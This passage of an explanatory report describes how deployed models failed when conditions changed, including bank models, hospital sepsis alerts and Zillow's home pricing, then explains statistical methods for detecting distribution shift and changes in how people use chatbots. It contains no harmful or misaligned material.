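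Retailers detected the change with little delay because they see their sales every day, but retraining quickly would not have solved the problem. Rael Cline, who runs the marketing-software firm Nozzle, described customers who wanted toilet paper one week and puzzles or gym equipment the next. A model retrained on the first week would have ordered too much toilet paper for the second. As with forecasts that repeat the last quarter's growth figure, fast adaptation helps only if the new pattern lasts longer than it takes to act on it. A human buyer can at least guess that a household that has stocked up won't need more. The size of the damage is unknown, because an unnamed retailer has little reason to publish what its wrong orders cost.

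Banks wait much longer than shops to learn outcomes. The Bank of England surveyed banks about their machine-learning models in August 2020, and about 35% reported that Covid had a negative effect on the models' performance (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). The sample was 26 banks with around 88% of UK bank assets (Bank of England, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*), so 35% is about nine banks.

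Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause was large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which let borrowers pause or reduce their payments. A model that has learned how often people stop paying after losing a job will predict badly if lenders suddenly excuse many of them from paying. Banks had to adjust such models' predictions to fit the new conditions.

The government guaranteed 100% of each Bounce Back Loan, and businesses could apply without a credit assessment. This got money out quickly when lenders didn't know which credit models to trust, but it postponed the work of identifying risky loans. By the end of the year, banks were using machine learning to find them among the loans they had already made.

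The survey graded effects only as small or large, so it can't show what the worse predictions cost. It also doesn't show when each bank noticed them. Even so, half of the banks said that machine learning and data science had become more important to their future operations, and none said they had become less important.

### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold suited to a certain mix of patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted how often patients passed a score of 6 before and after each hospital's first Covid case, with at most one alert per patient per day.

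| Week | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left a smaller and sicker group of patients. If none of the patients whose operations were cancelled would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with alerts from 9% to 14%. The remaining rise to 21% came from additional alerts.

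The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient, because nurses reported getting too many. A control chart could have triggered an alarm one to two weeks before the pause. In the nine weeks up to and including the first case, the weekly share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. The following week it was 10.6%, more than three standard deviations above the average. These figures pool all 24 hospitals, though, and those for a single hospital are noisier.

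An earlier alarm would not have settled whether to switch the model off. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the alerts may have been false or may have correctly identified very ill people. More than a quarter of hospitalised Covid patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Even a correct alert could lead to the wrong treatment, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, and Covid is a viral disease.

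Michigan's new rule was to send no alerts. This spared the nurses from alerts but also removed any warning the model might have given about patients with ordinary sepsis. The study counts alerts, not patient outcomes, so the harm from either choice is unknown.

### How Zillow priced homes

The American property website Zillow also reacted quickly to the pandemic. In early 2020, its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, stopped buying altogether. The change that ended the business came a year later and was much harder to detect.

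Zillow Offers, which started in 2018, bought homes for cash, made minor renovations and resold them. To set each offer, Zillow had to forecast the home's price three to six months ahead. It relied on human analysts and on pricing models related to the Zestimate, the home-value estimate on its website. In the spring of 2021 it introduced a neural-network version that gave more weight to a home's features and less to comparisons with repeat sales.

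Zillow said it wanted to earn money from the service rather than by betting on house prices. While the business was growing, it therefore aimed to keep its average profit or loss before interest within 2% of the sale price. Zillow's *Z Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021) shows how little margin for error this left. Of every $100 from resales that quarter, $87.10 had gone to buying the homes and $7.14 to renovation, holding and selling costs, which left a return of $5.76.

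With costs of about 7%, Zillow breaks even if it pays 93% of the eventual sale price. To keep the return within its limit, it can misjudge that price by only about 2% on average.

Such a business can lose money even when house prices rise. Suppose a home is worth $300,000 today and the model expects its price to rise 8% before resale, to $324,000. Zillow offers 93% of the predicted price, or $301,300. If the price rises only 2%, the home sells for $306,000, costs come to $21,400, and Zillow loses about $16,700, or 5.5% of the sale price.

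### From too much profit to closure

The first visible sign of trouble was that Zillow was making too much money on its homes. Executives noticed this in the spring of 2021, Parker and Putzier (2021) reported in *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* in the Wall Street Journal. The return was above the limit in the first quarter and, at 5.76%, almost three times the limit in the second. House prices were rising faster than the models predicted, so Zillow had been paying too little.

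The company responded by raising its offers. On the August call, chief executive Rich Barton described this as testing how sellers responded to price, and said more of them were accepting. The finance chief said the strong market was temporary and that returns should move back within the limit later in the year. Both men expected price growth to slow but did not know when.

Zillow also wanted to catch up with a larger rival, Opendoor, through a plan it called Project Ketchup. Parker and Putzier's sources said this meant offering well above the algorithm's and analysts' estimates of market value. Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter. In the third it bought 9,680 and sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. The value of its unsold homes rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion on 30 September 2021, according to Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results*.

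Fortune (2022) traced one of these homes, near Cincinnati. The owners listed it for $338,500, and Zillow bought it for $350,000 and almost immediately relisted it for $366,000. After three months it still had no buyer. Assuming average second-quarter costs, Zillow needed about $377,000 to break even, so it would probably have lost money even at its asking price.

In mid-October Zillow stopped signing contracts for the rest of the year. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) notes that the company blamed a backlog of renovations. On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it expected to sell them for, and it predicted another $240–265 million of losses.

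The second prediction was too pessimistic. Zillow's *4Q21 Shareholder Letter* (2022) reports total write-downs of $405 million, less than the $544–569 million expected, because the homes sold for more than the company had assumed. Within a year, Zillow had predicted prices too low, then too high, then too low again. The segment that contained Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

### A bad forecast or a bad decision?

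Barton blamed the forecasts. On the November call, Zillow (2021) told investors that returns had swung from 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5–7% in the fourth, a range its models had ruled out. Barton thought that the company could fix its forecasts in most markets, but that similar shocks would come again and a business large enough to be profitable would then put the whole company at risk.

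Zelman & Associates' *Zillow Has Ambitious iBuyer Goals* had warned about Zillow's forecasts in 2019, pointing out that its price index missed a shift in the housing market in 2018. Better software might not have prevented Zillow's losses. Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* argues that anyone who holds a large number of homes for five months is speculating on house prices, whether they want to or not.

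Opendoor's experience supports this. *One Year Later* (2022) compares the company's third-quarter 2022 results with Zillow's from a year earlier. Opendoor lost $928 million that quarter, and its write-down per unsold home was nearly identical to Zillow's. Opendoor had no Project Ketchup, but it also bought thousands of homes for more than it could resell them for.

The other explanation is that managers overrode or loosened their own limits. Current and former employees, competitors and business partners told BloombergQuint that the cause was how Zillow used its software rather than bad data or faulty code. The finance chief partly confirmed this on the November call, saying the company had decided to buy homes faster after its first-quarter results.

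An employee in southern California told Business Insider that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, although executives wanted 50–60%. The employee added, "No one pumped the brakes" (Inman, 2021). The 74% figure is uncertain because Barton said that only about 10% of serious sellers who requested an offer ended up selling to Zillow. The employee may have meant one region in a busy period, or a later stage of the process.

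Investors have made similar accusations in court. They allege that Project Ketchup changed how Zillow priced homes so that it could buy them faster, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision to let the investors sue as a group (*Jaeger v. Zillow Group*, 2025), and Zillow (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court in June. These rulings concern who may sue together, so they don't establish that the allegations are true. Opendoor settled a case about its pricing algorithm for $39 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor's $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026).

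Zillow lost money on a typical home because of the forecast, and it owned so many homes in large part because it had decided to buy faster. Homes sold in the fourth quarter lost an average of $24,738 each before interest. If Zillow had kept to its second-quarter pace in the third quarter, it would have bought 5,875 fewer homes and, at the same loss per home, saved about $145 million. The true saving could be larger, because the higher offers also increased the loss on each home. Separating that effect from the forecast error would require the model's valuation of every home and the price Zillow paid for it.

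Zillow was late to detect that the boom was fading because it learned its profit on a home only when the home sold. A home bought in July might not sell until the winter, and the profits that Zillow reported in August came from purchases made months before. The company raised its offers in response to those profits, when the boom was already fading. The share of sellers who accept an offer is available much sooner, and a sudden rise can mean that the offers are too high. But Zillow had raised its offers on purpose, so a rise could also have been the intended result.

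The 2% limit had the same delay because it was based on returns from homes that Zillow had already sold. Exceeding the limit also did not stop purchases, whereas a stock exchange's price limit halts trading automatically. A cap on the number or total value of unsold homes would have taken effect during the third quarter without any forecast, though it would have slowed the growth that managers wanted.

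Closing the business was an expensive response, but perhaps a good one. *One Year Later* estimates that the closure saved Zillow at least another billion dollars when the market worsened in 2022.

### Who reports a failure

These cases show how a deployed model can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often models fail, because failures are more likely to be reported. As a publicly traded company, Zillow had to publish its losses. A company that noticed the slowdown in July and quietly lowered its offers would have had nothing to announce. The retail examples have the same bias, since Heaven was writing about models that the pandemic had disrupted.

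The hospital study is somewhat better in this respect, because it includes hospitals where nobody is known to have complained. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at larger hospitals, while results at smaller ones were mixed. But all 24 hospitals belong to four health systems and use the same model.

The Bank of England's survey is the best guide to how often models got worse, because it also covered banks without problems. About two-thirds of the banks surveyed did not report worse performance, despite the size of the economic shock. That figure may be too favourable, because the banks were judging their own models and, in August 2020, many borrowers who would later default had not yet missed a payment.

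## Since 2021: continuous monitoring with a bounded false-alarm risk

Suppose a bank tests its fraud model every day by checking 200 random decisions. It raises an alarm if the error rate differs from the normal 5% at the 5% significance level. Even if nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% within two weeks and reaches 99% within three months.

Adding each day's results to one growing sample slows this down but doesn't prevent it, because the bank still risks a false alarm every day. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a standard test with a false-alarm limit of 10%. Its false-alarm rate stayed within that limit when they checked the data once, but quickly exceeded it when they checked repeatedly.

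The bank could divide its 5% false-alarm risk among all future tests. In the better of two schemes that Podkopaev and Ramdas examined, test number i gets a share of 6/(π²i²), and the shares add up to one. The first test then runs at the 3% level and the hundredth at 0.0003%, so detecting a change in the fourth month requires very strong evidence. CUSUM avoids this loss of sensitivity, but it controls only the average time until a false alarm and will eventually raise one.

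### Betting that something has changed

In *testing by betting*, a gambler starts with wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets that the old regime has ended. If nothing has changed, the bets must be fair or unfavorable to the gambler. The bank raises an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 20.

Suppose the gambler bets that the error rate has risen from 5% to 8%. Each error then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.6, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.968. These are the same likelihood ratios that CUSUM uses. They average 1 while the error rate is still 5%, so the bet is fair.

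The French mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that the probability of the wealth in such a game ever reaching 1/α is at most α. If many gamblers each stop on reaching 20, their average wealth can never exceed 1, so at most 5% of them can reach 20. A threshold of 20 therefore limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% over the whole life of the monitor. CUSUM relies on the same inequality but gives the gambler a new stake at every outcome, whereas here the gambler gets only one.

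| Day | Errors in 200 checks | Day's factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.03 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 16 | 5.03 | 6.26 |
| 4 | 16 | 5.03 | 31.5 |

The alarm comes on day 4, the third day of the higher error rate. Without the normal first day, it would have come after two bad days, because the gambler loses money on normal days.

The gambler can change the bet before each outcome. Guessing 8% when the new rate is 20% slows the alarm but doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee. But the normal rate of 5% has to be right, or the bets are not fair.

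### Ranking each new score

While it waits for outcomes, a bank can bet on a score that it calculates from each payment, such as the model's confidence. It would then need to know how that score is normally distributed. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues removed this requirement in 2003 with the *conformal test martingale*. (A martingale is a quantity that behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game.)

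The method ranks each new score among all the scores so far. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) gives a short proof of why this works. If nothing has changed, all t! orderings of t scores are equally likely, and (t − 1)! of them put the newest score at any given rank. Every rank therefore has probability 1/t, whatever the distribution. Dividing the rank by t, after a small random adjustment, gives a number p that is uniform between 0 and 1. The gambler then multiplies the wealth by

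1 + η(p − 0.5)

where η is the size and direction of the bet. With η = 1, a score that ranks at 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and one at 0.3 multiplies it by 0.8. The gambler learns η from the earlier ranks.

It may be possible to improve on Ville's threshold because the normal behaviour of the ranks is known exactly, and *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) proposes a way to do so. MAPIE offers ready-made software, and its *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier* documents one version that mainly detects shifts in one direction and another that covers more kinds of change but needs a warm-up period.

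The method's weakness is that scores from the new regime join the pool, so a gambler who doesn't win soon after the change finds it steadily harder to win. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 400 normal scores followed by 2,000 that are one standard deviation higher on average. The first shifted scores rank at about 0.76 on average. The average rank falls to 0.63 after 400 of them have entered the pool and to 0.54 by the end, close to the 0.5 of an unchanged stream.

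An early change is the hardest to detect. If the shift is present from the first score, all the scores come from the same distribution, so the method has no change to find. When Podkopaev and Ramdas put 100 normal examples before a shift that lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, the method raised an alarm in only a small fraction of 50 runs.

### Comparing with a fixed sample

Ranking every new score against the same reference data, collected before monitoring begins, is an imperfect remedy because a finite sample is always slightly unrepresentative, and the gambler can profit from that. With 500 reference scores, new scores from an unchanged regime typically have an average rank about 0.013 above or below 0.5. A gambler who discovers the direction and bets the ideal amount reaches a wealth of 20 after about 3,000 such scores, or 15 days at 200 a day.

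Shaer and colleagues charge the gambler for this advantage. Each bet now multiplies the wealth by

1 + c[η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε], with ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

Here n is the number of reference scores, and c is a constant that keeps the wealth from going negative. The charge ε is large enough to cover the sampling error unless the reference sample is unusually unrepresentative, which happens with probability at most δ. With n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, as in the paper's simulations, ε is 0.039, so the wealth can grow steadily only if the average rank moves outside 0.461 to 0.539. If the scores follow a bell curve, the method will reliably detect only shifts of more than about 0.14 standard deviations. With 100 reference scores, that threshold rises to 0.44 standard deviations.

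The 5% limit on false alarms also applies only if the reference sample is representative. The limit rises to 14.5% when the risk of an unrepresentative sample is included. Some allowance for this risk is unavoidable. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, prove that a test that kept false alarms to 5% for every possible reference sample and every distribution would detect any given change at most 5% of the time.

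On photographs with 15 types of artificial distortion, detection was faster with the fixed sample than with the growing pool when the sample contained at least 500 images, but not when it contained 100. Shaer's team also proved that the method eventually detects any change large enough to overcome the charge. No such guarantee had existed for the growing pool.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a fixed sample of 500 scores to monitor models that screen prompts for unsafe content. The paper doesn't prove that its false-alarm limit holds when the sample is reused, but reports false alarms in at most 1% of test streams. Those streams were drawn from the same 500 scores, so the sample matched them perfectly and the test could not reveal false alarms caused by an unrepresentative sample.

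### After a long quiet period

A gambler who bets the same way every day steadily loses money while nothing changes. After 30 normal days, the gambler who bet on a rise to 8% has less than a billionth of a billionth of the original wealth and must win back the loss. Liu and colleagues prove that for constant bets of this kind, the detection delay grows in proportion to the length of the quiet period.

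Shaer and colleagues reduced the losses by cancelling small bets, but their detector still took longer to detect shifts that came later. For a shift of one standard deviation, Liu's team measured a median delay of 24 scores when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal scores.

Their own method divides the initial wealth among many gamblers who start at different times. Each keeps its share in cash until its turn, so the one that starts just after the change has lost nothing. The shares are

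π_s = ln 2 × (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2))

for the gambler that starts at step s. They add up to 1, which keeps Ville's inequality valid for the total. They also shrink slowly, so late starters still have something to bet with.

The table shows approximate average delays when this idea is applied to the bank, with one new gambler a day. For simplicity, every gambler knows the normal rate is 5% and bets on 8%.

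| Normal days before the rise to 8% | One gambler from the start | A new gambler each day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 days | 2.5 days |
| 30 | 28 days | 6 days |
| 365 | 317 days | 8 days |

The gambler that starts on day 366 has 0.005% of the initial wealth and must multiply it about 370,000-fold. But wealth grows exponentially, so this takes only two days longer than for the gambler that starts on day 31. A tuned CUSUM needs 3.4 days in every row and raises a false alarm every 500 days.

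In the full method, the gamblers don't know what kind of change to expect, so each one spreads its money over every possible split between cash, a bet that scores will rise and a bet that they will fall. The splits that earn the most money are given more weight. The user sets only α and δ.

In simulations, the detection delay grew by 2 to 4 scores each time the quiet period before the change became 2.7 times as long. On distorted photographs, with 1,000 reference images and 8,000 normal images before the change, the median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the detector by Shaer's team. Across the experiments, the new method was two to five times as fast as the older detectors after the longest quiet periods (4,000 to 8,000 observations). The older detectors were faster in one case, when the distortion began after only 125 normal images.

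The photograph experiments provide weaker evidence about false alarms because their 150 runs combine 15 distortions with only 10 random selections of images. If the normal images were the same for all 15 distortions, the runs provided only 10 independent tests for false alarms. The method is also computationally demanding over long periods, because ten times as many observations take more than a hundred times as much computation.

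### Why some extra delay is unavoidable

Liu and colleagues also prove that every detector must slow down under this guarantee, even one that knows the old and new distributions exactly. If a long future period is split into 1,000 equal windows, the chances of a false alarm in the separate windows can add up to at most 5%, so at least one window has a chance of 0.005% or less.

Now suppose the change comes at the start of that window. To catch it before the window ends, an alarm that would have had a probability of 0.005% without the change must become likely. The evidence needed grows with the logarithm of the number of windows, and each observation adds only a limited amount, on average the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old. The delay must therefore grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the quiet period. Liu's method achieves this rate, although the constants in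 its guarantee are much larger than those in the lower bound.

The result does not apply to CUSUM, because CUSUM is allowed to keep raising false alarms at a steady rate. CUSUM is probably the better choice for a bank that can investigate a false alarm every 500 days. A lifetime limit makes more sense if one false alarm would do serious harm, for example by shutting down a service.

### The exact odds of the next rank

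The charge ε protects against the worst plausible reference sample, so it is usually too high. Kuang and Xia replaced it with an exact calculation. The n reference scores leave n + 1 gaps into which a new score can fall. If nothing has changed, the probability that score number t falls into gap j is

(1 + number of earlier new scores in gap j)/(n + t)

Three reference scores leave four gaps into which a new score can fall, each with probability 1/4. If the first new score falls into the top gap, that gap's probability rises to 2/5 and the others fall to 1/5, because the top gap is now more likely to be wide. Bets at these odds are exactly fair, so the 5% limit needs no extra allowance δ, though it is an average over possible reference samples.

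In nine simulated settings, the test needed 10–23% fewer observations than the method by Shaer's team to detect 80% of changes. The difference was much larger with small reference samples. With 20 reference images, the test detected 80% of severe distortions within 28 images. The method with the growing pool needed 176, and the method with the charge had not reached 80% after 5,000.

Kuang and Xia also addressed a type of change that bets on the average rank miss. If scores spread out more around the same middle, high and low ranks cancel out and the average stays at 0.5. A second bet, on the ranks' distance from the middle, detected nearly all such changes within 1,000 observations, while the bets on the average detected almost none. Splitting the wealth equally between the two bets has little downside, since it only doubles the growth required for either one to raise an alarm.

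But the odds adapt to the new scores, so the evidence still fades. With 1,000 reference scores and an immediate change, the average gain available from each bet halves after about 1,000 observations. For late changes, Kuang and Xia's bound on the delay grows roughly with the square root of the quiet period, which is faster than the logarithmic growth Liu's team achieved. Neither team tested its method against the other's.

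A small reference sample also limits how often a test can detect a change, however long monitoring continues, because new scores improve the bank's estimate of the new distribution but not of the old one. With 100 reference scores on a bell curve and an immediate shift of 0.1 standard deviations, Kuang and Xia's formula gives a maximum detection rate of 26% for any test that works for every distribution.

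### Testing for harm

All these tests on scores look for change, and much change is harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed testing the model's *risk* instead, meaning its average loss, such as its error rate. Their method calculates an upper limit for the normal risk from a sample with known outcomes. As new outcomes arrive, it updates a lower limit for the current risk, built by betting or a related technique so that it stays valid however often the bank looks. The alarm goes off when

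lower limit for current risk > upper limit for normal risk + tolerance

The user chooses the tolerance. With 5 percentage points, a rise in the bank's error rate from 5% to 8% would count as harmless.

In one experiment, a network that reads handwritten digits received distorted images, and the alarm had a tolerance of 10 points. Only shifting the digits from their usual position consistently set off the alarm, although this is arguably the distortion that least affects a human reader. In a separate simulation, conformal martingales behaved much the same during a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one, even though their scores used the true outcomes.

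When conditions may drift, the method tests the average risk since monitoring began, which makes it slow to detect a change after a long quiet period. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 20% after a normal year, the average takes another six months to pass 10%. Starting a new test at every outcome avoids this delay but gives up the lifetime guarantee. If each test has a 5% limit, the guaranteed average run length is only 20 outcomes, and guaranteeing 100,000 requires a limit of 0.001% per test. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another detector for harmful shifts, whose expected delay is shorter for larger increases in loss.

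### What inputs alone cannot show

Risk tracking has to wait for outcomes, so it is tempting to look for harm in the inputs. For a pure concept shift, this is impossible. Let a(x_1, …, x_t) be 1 if a monitor has raised an alarm after seeing these inputs, and 0 if it hasn't. Then

P(alarm by time t) = Σ a(x_1, …, x_t) P(x_1, …, x_t)

where the sum runs over all possible sequences of inputs. The outcomes Y do not appear anywhere in this formula. If P(Y|X) changes while the distribution of the inputs stays the same, the probability of an alarm stays the same too. A monitor with a 5% limit on false alarms therefore detects a pure concept shift at most 5% of the time.

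The proof also covers monitors that use the model's predictions or confidence, because the model calculates those from the inputs. A real attack may not stay pure, because criminals who succeed will probably try more payments, but the bank will already have lost money by then.

### Estimating errors without outcomes

Any method that estimates errors from inputs must therefore assume something about how inputs and outcomes are related. The simplest method uses the model's own probabilities. If the model approves a payment to which it assigns a 10% probability of fraud, the bank counts a tenth of an error. This assumes that 10% of such payments are still fraudulent, but a concept shift can change that share.

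A bank can instead reweight its old results to match the new inputs. Suppose the model was wrong on 10% of foreign payments and 4% of domestic ones, and foreign payments then rise from a sixth of the total to half. The estimated error rate rises from 5% to 7%. This assumes that P(Y|X) hasn't changed, and that the old data contain every type of payment now arriving.

A third method assumes label shift, which changes how common fraud is but not what it looks like. The earlier model catches 90% of positive cases and wrongly flags 30% of negative ones. If the share of cases it flags falls from 60% to 36%, the method estimates that positives have dropped from half of all cases to 10%, and that the error rate is 28%. But the flagged share would also be 36% if positives were still half of all cases and the model now caught only 42% of them, in which case the true error rate would be 44%.

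Podkopaev and Ramdas object that nobody can verify such assumptions from the inputs, and that real changes are often more complicated. For instance, an epidemic can change how common a disease is while mutations change its symptoms.

Outcomes make it possible to test the assumptions. *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) ranks each example only among earlier ones with the same label, so a change in the share of fraud alone doesn't count as evidence of concept shift. A separate bet tests for changes in the labels themselves. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts to mild input shifts by reweighting. It classifies each harmful shift it detects as either a concept shift or an input shift too extreme to adapt to.

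A bank that knows only a few outcomes can combine them with a second model's predictions, an approach called *prediction-powered* estimation. Suppose the second model predicts that 6% of today's decisions are wrong. The bank checks 200 of these decisions and finds 16 errors (8%), while the model predicted 10 (5%). The predictions are 3 percentage points too low in this sample, so the bank adds 3 points to the overall figure and gets 9%. If the predictions are good, this estimate is less noisy than one from the 200 checks alone.

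*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this approach to deployed models. The correction doesn't require accurate guesses, but the checked decisions must be a random sample of current ones. Calling the cardholders with the riskiest payments doesn't give a random sample, and outcomes from two months ago aren't current.

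## Since 2022: changes in how people use chatbots

What people ask chatbots has changed considerably since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most of the public evidence comes from studies by the companies that run them. Unlike a bank, which eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, these companies seldom find out whether a chatbot's advice was good, so they have to judge from what people ask and how they react to the answers.

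### What people ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Six of its seven authors worked at or with OpenAI. A language model classified one message from each conversation by whether it was probably part of someone's job, using up to ten earlier messages as context. For example, a request to rewrite a complaint to HR counts as work, but a question about whether ice helps with pimples does not.

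The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. Work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold. The table adds the main changes in topic and some figures for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The ChatGPT figures are based on messages, and the Claude figures on conversations.

| Use | Earlier share | Later share |
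|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, unrelated to work | 53% (June 2024) | 73% (June 2025) |
| ChatGPT, writing | 36% (July 2024) | 24% (a year later) |
| ChatGPT, seeking information | 14% (July 2024) | 24% (a year later) |
| ChatGPT, technical help | 12% (July 2024) | about 5% (a year later) |
| Claude, personal use | 35% (November 2025) | 42% (February 2026) |
| Claude, coursework | 19% (November 2025) | 12% (February 2026) |

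The share of ChatGPT messages about work kept falling until at least December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). By August 2026 more than a billion people were using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that 7.8% of messages now involve images or other media, up from 2% in mid-2024, and that people over 35 send a growing share of messages in nearly every country.

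Some of these changes happened because people switched products. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, leaves out company accounts and the coding agent Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use. Anthropic's March report, *Learning curves* (2026), describes programmers moving from Claude's chat window to its coding tools. Monitoring only the chat window would wrongly suggest that people were programming less.

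Chatbot use also varies with the calendar. Anthropic attributes part of the drop in coursework to winter holidays. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. That weekly swing is about twice the 7-point rise between November and February. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

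Anthropic's earlier reports each used about a week of data, which is too little to tell a lasting change from a seasonal one. Anthropic now samples conversations every day, so it will eventually be able to compare each week with the same week a year earlier.

### Old models and new prompts

New kinds of prompts are an input shift, which does no harm if the model answers them as well as the old ones. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) tested whether models do this, using WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for letting researchers use what they wrote.

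The researchers took 479,000 English opening prompts and their answers from April 2023 to May 2024 and built 192 settings in which a model trained on one part of the data had to answer prompts from another. The test prompts came from a later period in 64 settings, a different group of users in 56, and a different region in 72. Users were grouped by how early they joined and how much they wrote.

Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three small open models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 sets of prompts and answers, producing 81 models. In each test, they compared one of these models with another that had the same base but better-matched training data. For a test on Parisian prompts, the second model was trained on other Parisian prompts. For the tests over time, it was trained on data from all periods up to and including the test period. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, compared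 the two models' answers to 100 prompts and picked the better one or declared a tie.

The paper's "73% average loss" means that the mismatched model lost 73% of these comparisons, not that its answers became 73% worse. A model could lose every comparison by a tiny margin. The loss rate also differed widely between the three kinds of test. Similarity in the table is the MAUVE score, which averaged 0.96 for random samples from the whole collection. The published shares add up to slightly less than 100%.

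| Difference between training and test prompts | Lost | Won | Tied | Similarity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Region | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

Excluding ties, the older models lost about 54% of the comparisons over time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The losses tended to grow as the training data got older, so the effect is probably real, but it was modest over roughly a year. Models tested on a different group of users or a different region almost never won.

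Prompts from different user groups had slightly higher similarity scores than prompts from different periods, yet the models lost twice as often in the tests across groups. The design of the experiment partly explains this. In the tests over time, both models had learned from early prompts, while in the tests across groups, their training data came from entirely separate groups.

Prolific users may be another part of the explanation. Some people in WildChat repeatedly send the same template with different details. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but the training data for a rival model trained on the same group could still have included prompts almost identical to those in the test. Both published examples from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about college sports. If a few people wrote much of a region's data, the test partly measures how well a model has learned their habits.

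The experiment doesn't show how a large commercial chatbot would perform, since such models learn from far more varied data than the 5,000 or 10,000 examples used here. The judge, an OpenAI model, may also have favoured the rivals for a superficial reason, because all the models were trained to imitate answers from OpenAI's models.

### New people or new habits

The mix of prompts can change because existing users change their habits or because different people start using the chatbot. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) separated these causes by following 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Over those six months, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of all Copilot tasks, and text generation rose from 6% to 12%.

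Individual users changed much less than the population as a whole. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, measured by sentence length, which was about a third of the population's change. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals, and were present from the first conversations. People who joined later behaved differently from those who had joined earlier.

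Chatterji and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about ChatGPT. They attribute the falling share of work messages mainly to changes within each *cohort*, the people who signed up in the same period. The earliest users' share of non-work messages rose almost exactly as everyone else's did.

Both findings can be correct. The studies cover different products, periods and kinds of behaviour, and a cohort's mix of uses can change even if no member's does. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot only for work, 100 only for private purposes, and each sends 10 messages a day. If the private users start sending 30, the cohort's non-work share rises from 50% to 75%, although nobody has taken up a new use. Chatterji's team counted messages, so heavier users have more influence on the result, while Hicke and Tomlinson gave each person in a group equal weight.

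A cohort also changes as people leave it. Anthropic found that people who had signed up a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. On the same narrow tasks, people who had signed up at least six months earlier also had a success rate about 3 percentage points higher, as judged by Claude. They may have learned to use Claude better, or people who got poor results may have stopped using it.

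OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that after six months, people send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of kinds of task is a running total, so it can only go up. In the Copilot data, the number of different tasks people pursued in each quarter of their history fell by 10–30%.

### Monitoring each cohort separately

A company can calculate how much of a change comes from new people. If cohort c sends a share w_c of all messages, and a share r_c of those messages asks for personal advice, the overall share is

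R = Σ w_c r_c

and its change between two dates is
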